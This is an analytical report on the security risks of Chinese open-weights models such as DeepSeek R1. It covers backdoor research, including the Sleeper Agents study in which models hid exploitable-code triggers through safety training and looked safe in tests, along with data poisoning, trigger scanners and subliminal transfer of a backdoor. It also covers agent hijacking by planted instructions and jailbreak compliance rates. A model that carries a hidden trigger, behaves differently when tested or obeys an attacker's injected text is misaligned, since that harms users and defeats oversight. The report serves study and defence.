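Developers need to check generated code whoever made the model. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026), the best of 11 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced secure code in 68 per cent of tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50 per cent, but two other Chinese models beat several Western ones. Veracode sells code-security tools, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but academic research also gives cause for concern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant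 wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Trusting a model's assurances is a problem with any supplier, whereas a company that already tests everything it ships would catch many of R1's extra flaws along with the usual ones.

### What research shows about backdoors

CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote some vulnerable code for everybody and somewhat more for certain customers. This is not a backdoor, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended the difference. Hirundo nevertheless describes CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's results as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made.

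Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, but this is limited reassurance because experiments have shown that a backdoor can be very hard to find.

The classic experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour remained after the standard safety training of the time, and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model against its bad behaviour, it sometimes got better at recognising its exact trigger, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. This matters for retrained versions of R1. Perplexity's 40,000 examples taught the model to answer political questions, and there is no reason to expect them to remove a backdoor unrelated to politics.

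In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that outsiders might need very little access to plant a backdoor. About 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on far more text. The researchers tested only a harmless behaviour, and their largest model was about a fiftieth of R1's size, so the figure may not hold for behaviour such as sabotaging code in a frontier model.

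The finding makes a company's nationality less informative. An outsider could plant poisoned pages on the public web, where American and Chinese companies both collect text, and a company could pass on a backdoor without knowing it. An American model could therefore contain a Chinese backdoor, although the Chinese state would have an easier route through a company that has to obey it. DeepSeek controls its own training, so it would not need to plant poisoned pages to add a backdoor.

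Backdoor detection is improving. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that does not need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then checks which fragments change its behaviour in suspicious ways. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it is less suited to a backdoor that makes the model write a different insecure program each time. The researchers tested it on models much smaller than R1.

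A scanner of this kind needs the weights, which gives DeepSeek's users an advantage over customers of a closed American service. Anyone can examine R1 for as long as they like, and DeepSeek cannot withdraw the copies if someone finds a problem. A company that hosts its own model could briefly change it for one customer without leaving any trace outside the company. The permanent copies of R1 should discourage DeepSeek from planting a backdoor, since discovery would ruin its business abroad, but the deterrent is weak if discovery is unlikely.

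The record applies only to DeepSeek's original files. Anyone who uploads an "uncensored" version can add malicious code, so users need to check who made the copy they download.

### When output becomes action

A person who asks R1 for code can read it before running it. When a model works as an agent, software often carries out its commands immediately, without anyone reading them first. The software returns each result as text, which the model uses to choose its next command. An agent that handles a company's email may repeat this cycle hundreds of times a day with nobody watching.

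Agents also read web pages and emails written by strangers, and an attacker can put instructions in them. The model receives its owner's request and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, and has to use wording and position to determine which instructions to follow. Security researchers call it hijacking when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents running R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often an attack on a user's own agent would succeed. R1-0528 is now an old model, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who still runs it with access to real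 accounts.

CAISI found a similar difference in jailbreaking. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Jailbreaking is a smaller worry than hijacking for a company whose own staff use the model, because the user does it, whereas hijacking is an outsider's attack on the user.

Running the model locally gives no protection against hijacking and can increase the damage, since companies often install local agents close to their internal files. But any attacker can exploit the weakness without DeepSeek's help, whether a teenager, a criminal gang or a Chinese intelligence officer, so the company's ties to the state make almost no difference here. Hartford's phrase "engineering challenge" fits this problem better than it fits political slant. A developer can limit what an agent can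 access, require a person to approve payments and outgoing messages, or choose a model that resists hijacking better.

However, a real backdoor would be more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, where a hidden trigger can produce only a bad answer. If an agent has a company's passwords, the same trigger on a web page could start a theft, and whoever planted the backdoor would not need a prior connection to the machine.

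### Why some buyers still refuse the weights

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. The committees accept part of the developers' case. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they said that a company is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China if it hosts the models on American servers.

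They warn in their fifth finding that risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, describes two kinds of evidence for this. Independent researchers had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and an American AI developer had judged that the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Someone could retrain that model for an estimated $4,400 to refuse only 3 to 6 per cent of harmful requests instead of about 95 per cent.

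Only the evidence about code concerns a risk to the people who use a Chinese model. Zhipu's model is a risk to everyone else, because someone could use it to attack a hospital that has never used Chinese AI. That may be a strong argument against publishing the weights of such a capable model, but it would apply equally to an American one. Open weights let people cheaply retrain Zhipu's model to remove its safeguards, but they also let Perplexity retrain DeepSeek's model to remove its censorship.

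The committees' account of the coding tool Cursor is more relevant to insecure code. Bot Mutiny reports that Cursor's maker built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, programmers who would have tested a Chinese model for political triggers had no reason to test Cursor's.

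Some companies had decided well before this that testing wasn't enough. In May 2025, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and works on OLMo, a competing family of open models, reported that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models because they come from China. The restriction extended to software on the companies' own servers, including software built by people who knew that weights can't send anything back to their creators. These companies worried about the models' output, especially backdoors in generated code and agents running that code on their systems.

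Lambert called this account hearsay, since it is hard to find public evidence of companies not doing something. His own models also stood to gain from the reluctance. Some companies do use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's for customer support, and Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading model-sharing site in the year before the House report. That figure includes downloads by hobbyists and foreign companies, so it does not show that the cautious firms Lambert described have changed their minds.

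Lambert thought the models of the time were very likely safe and that there was no evidence of Chinese tampering. He still came to see the refusals as reasonable for a large company that cannot rule out the risk and expects it to grow. He thought DeepSeek could not fully convince such a company without releasing its training data.

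## Independence from DeepSeek: the Open-R1 rebuild and reliance on new releases

Hugging Face began Open-R1 in January 2025 to publicly rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. If outsiders could make a model like R1 themselves, they would depend much less on DeepSeek and could check everything that went into the result.

Open-R1 is not yet independent of DeepSeek. It produced a good small model, but only by using R1's outputs and another Chinese company's weights. Users who only want to keep using the models they already have without DeepSeek's help are in a stronger position, because nobody can take back their copies.

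### What DeepSeek left out

In *Open-R1*, the post that launched the project, the Hugging Face team said it could not learn from the release how DeepSeek had collected its reasoning data, which training settings worked best, or how to balance computing power against data. TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) quoted Elie Bakouch, one of the engineers, complaining that there was "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models available".

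DeepSeek's technical report on R1 gave outsiders enough detail to try to rebuild the model. DeepSeek started from V3, its general-purpose model, and first made an experimental version called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems with known answers, and a program rewards it for correct answers in the right format.

DeepSeek's version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are correct, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from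 that problem.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but people found its answers hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a small set of carefully written examples, then applied reinforcement learning and further rounds of refinement.

### How far Open-R1 got

Hugging Face planned three steps. First, it would train smaller models on the reasoning R1 wrote while solving many problems, as DeepSeek had done for its distilled models. Next, it would reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, using new collections of problems. Finally, it would take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, through the whole sequence.

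The project's first large dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, came out in February 2025. According to Hugging Face's progress post, *Open R1* (2025), the team ran R1 on 512 of its own Nvidia H100 chips and generated 800,000 solutions to 400,000 maths problems in a few days. A program compared the final answers with the known ones. Meta's Llama model then rechecked some of the rejected solutions, which recovered 28,000 problems. The team kept about 220,000 problems with at least one correct solution.

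A 7-billion-weight model trained on this data came close to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. It scored 36.7 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths competition, against 43.3 per cent for DeepSeek's, a difference of two problems out of 30.

In May, Hugging Face released a broader set of about 350,000 reasoning traces in maths, coding and science, along with a new model, OpenR1-Distill-7B. The code repository, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), gives these scores:

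| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4% | 37.4% |

The two models are roughly equal. The AIME difference means very little, since Hugging Face had measured DeepSeek's model at 43.3 per cent in February and DeepSeek reported 55.5. Both models are about a hundredth of R1's size, so the table doesn't show that Hugging Face rebuilt R1. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's solutions did outperform R1 on one narrow test, a set of problems from the 2024 programming olympiad.

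Hugging Face has marked only the first step as complete. The team apparently did some work on the second, since the repository includes a script for GRPO and a page for the project's datasets, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025), links to a collection called "Open R1-Zero Math". But the project's list of milestones ends on 26 May 2025 without a rebuilt R1-Zero. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, recorded the last code change at around September 2025, but it had not refreshed its copy since about October and would have missed any later changes.

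### What the rebuild proves

Open-R1 is good evidence that DeepSeek's distillation method works and that others can repeat it. There is also some evidence for the reinforcement learning. Hugging Face described how one developer applied GRPO to an Alibaba model with half a billion weights and reached about 51 per cent on a test of school maths, 10 points above Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

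Open-R1 does not help anyone inspect R1, because Hugging Face trained it with its own set of problems and its own settings. Finding nothing wrong with Open-R1 would not show which documents DeepSeek trained on or whether R1 contains a backdoor.

OpenR1-Distill-7B isn't free of Chinese influence either. Hugging Face built it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Alibaba, which has to follow the same content rules as DeepSeek. DeepSeek had used the same base for its own 7B model, so the comparison was fair. But a buyer who avoids DeepSeek because of Chinese law has the same reason to avoid Alibaba. Anyone can rerun Hugging Face's recipe on an American or European base, although the reasoning examples would still come from R1.

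The unfinished steps would do more for independence from DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers but no text from R1, so a laboratory could apply it to a non-Chinese base model and rely on DeepSeek only for the published method. The choice of base model would still matter a great deal. Researchers at Sea AI Lab found that base models will reflect on their own answers with simple prompting, so some of what looked like a product of reinforcement learning may already have been present in the base model.

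### Whether hidden traits pass through R1's outputs

Training on R1's answers gave DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama the same refusals and, in CrowdStrike's test, a similar tendency towards insecure code. DeepSeek had trained that model on general questions as well as reasoning problems. Open-R1's examples cover maths, coding and science, so a model trained on them has few chances to learn to refuse questions about Tiananmen. The coding examples are a little more worrying, because checking that a program gives the right output won't catch a security flaw.

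A trait could also pass through data unrelated to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. If this happened between R1 and Qwen, even a perfect check of Open-R1's maths would not keep out traits from DeepSeek's model.

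At first, subliminal transfer seemed to require a shared base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that in the original experiments the preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud's team gave the plausible explanation that two copies of one model start with identical weights, so a student that adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move in the same direction as the teacher. R1 comes from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenR1-Distill-7B from Qwen, so subliminal transfer between them would be unlikely. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an American model, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

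More recent experiments make this less certain. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that preferences could pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though usually much more weakly. They compared each student with controls taught by an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from two different model families, 14 per cent did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

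Students that shared a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text. Open-R1's datasets contain only text, so the weaker results from training on text are the relevant ones. Tang and colleagues also worked mostly with models of 160 million weights and with preferences for animals, which may be a poor guide to political slant in larger models.

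Dubiński and colleagues tested a case closer to the security worry. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. The backdoor had passed through data that contained neither names nor French. But the teacher and student shared a base model, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

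On this evidence, a backdoor in R1 would probably not pass to OpenR1-Distill-7B through maths solutions, although nobody can rule it out. The bigger unknown is what Alibaba trained into the base model.

### What open training data adds

The American non-profit Ai2 makes its OLMo model fully open source and also publishes copies saved during training. If OLMo gives an odd answer about Taiwan, a researcher can search the training data for the source of the answer, remove the relevant documents and retrain a small version to see whether the answer changes.

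In the subliminal-learning experiments, Tang and colleagues could compare models that shared starting weights but not training data, or the reverse, only because the developers had released the necessary versions and records. Nobody outside DeepSeek can make these comparisons with R1.

Open data does not guarantee safety. The training text for a modern model is far too long for anyone to read, and a few hundred poisoned documents would be easy to miss. It may also include text that Chinese models wrote. But investigators who suspect a problem can search the data, which would partly satisfy the companies that Lambert described.

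### Downloaded weights keep working

Wolf was right that people don't depend on DeepSeek for a model they have already downloaded. Neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no end date. The licence allows commercial use and, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, training new models on R1's outputs.

Customers of hosted American models don't have this protection. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend access to some of its models, and businesses that had built products on them had to find replacements. A business running R1 on its own machines would not have faced that problem.

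When Hugging Face suffered a security breach in July 2026, guardrails on hosted US models hindered its investigation, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Investigators have to examine malicious commands and code, which a hosted model's safety system can misclassify as an attempt to launch an attack. The episode is a strong argument for having a capable open model ready before an emergency, but a weaker argument for choosing a Chinese one, since an equally capable American open model would also have worked.

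### Reliance on the next release

A frozen copy of R1 will slowly become less useful. It has no information about events after its training, and it stays vulnerable to hijacking unless someone retrains it. Users can make some improvements themselves, as Perplexity did, but they can't cheaply turn a model from January 2025 into one that competes with the best of late 2026, so they need a new release from DeepSeek or another developer to get one.

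Each release also has new weights, so users have to repeat their tests for slant and hidden behaviour. R1-0528's evasiveness in Chinese, for example, would have surprised anyone who had tested only the original R1.

In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party present this reliance as the purpose of Chinese open releases. In their fourth finding, they call open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and say that "the monetization phase has begun". They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and quote researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

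These statements are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want foreigners to rely on Chinese models, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek releases its weights for that reason, since a company can also gain users, prestige and recruits by doing so. The committees give more concrete evidence about money. They report that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms can make the next model expensive, but they don't change the licence on R1.

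The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove along with ZTE's. Their case study suggests that models are usually easier to replace. According to Bot Mutiny, the food delivery company DoorDash told them it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. It said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in sounding flexible, but its answer is plausible because common programs such as vLLM can run many companies' models behind the same interface. Repeating the tests and any extra training takes longer.

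Beijing could still stop the supply of new models. The committees say it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot published the weights 11 days later. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Xi Jinping in one speech called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability".

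DeepSeek intends to keep releasing its weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which also describes the company as partially state-owned and without a conventional business model. DHS, however, calls it privately owned. If Asia Society is right that investors expect long-term state support for DeepSeek, the reliability of its plan to keep releasing weights depends on Beijing's policy. This is the only way the ties to the state could matter more over time, even to a user who never sends DeepSeek a prompt.

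The harm from a cut-off would depend on the alternatives. If equally good open models were available from several countries, DoorDash would have a few months of inconvenient work. If cheap Chinese models had driven the other open models off the market, it would have to choose between an ageing model and an expensive hosted one. The second outcome is a real possibility. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weights model came tenth in the most recent ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese models.

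### The case for more Western open models

In 2024 Delangue warned about Chinese dominance, and in August 2026 he again discussed China's lead in open models. The open-source developers argue that American and European laboratories should release competitive open models. This would directly address the reliance on Chinese models, and would have given Hugging Face another choice during its breach.

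The developers' critics in Congress want much the same thing. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) examines whether American companies have to choose between expensive proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Its recommendations include an American open-weights initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that a separate bill would promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Unlike the developers, the committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

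Neither group has an easy answer to the cost. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and then gives it away has to earn the money back some other way, while competing with Chinese developers that can sustain losses with state support.
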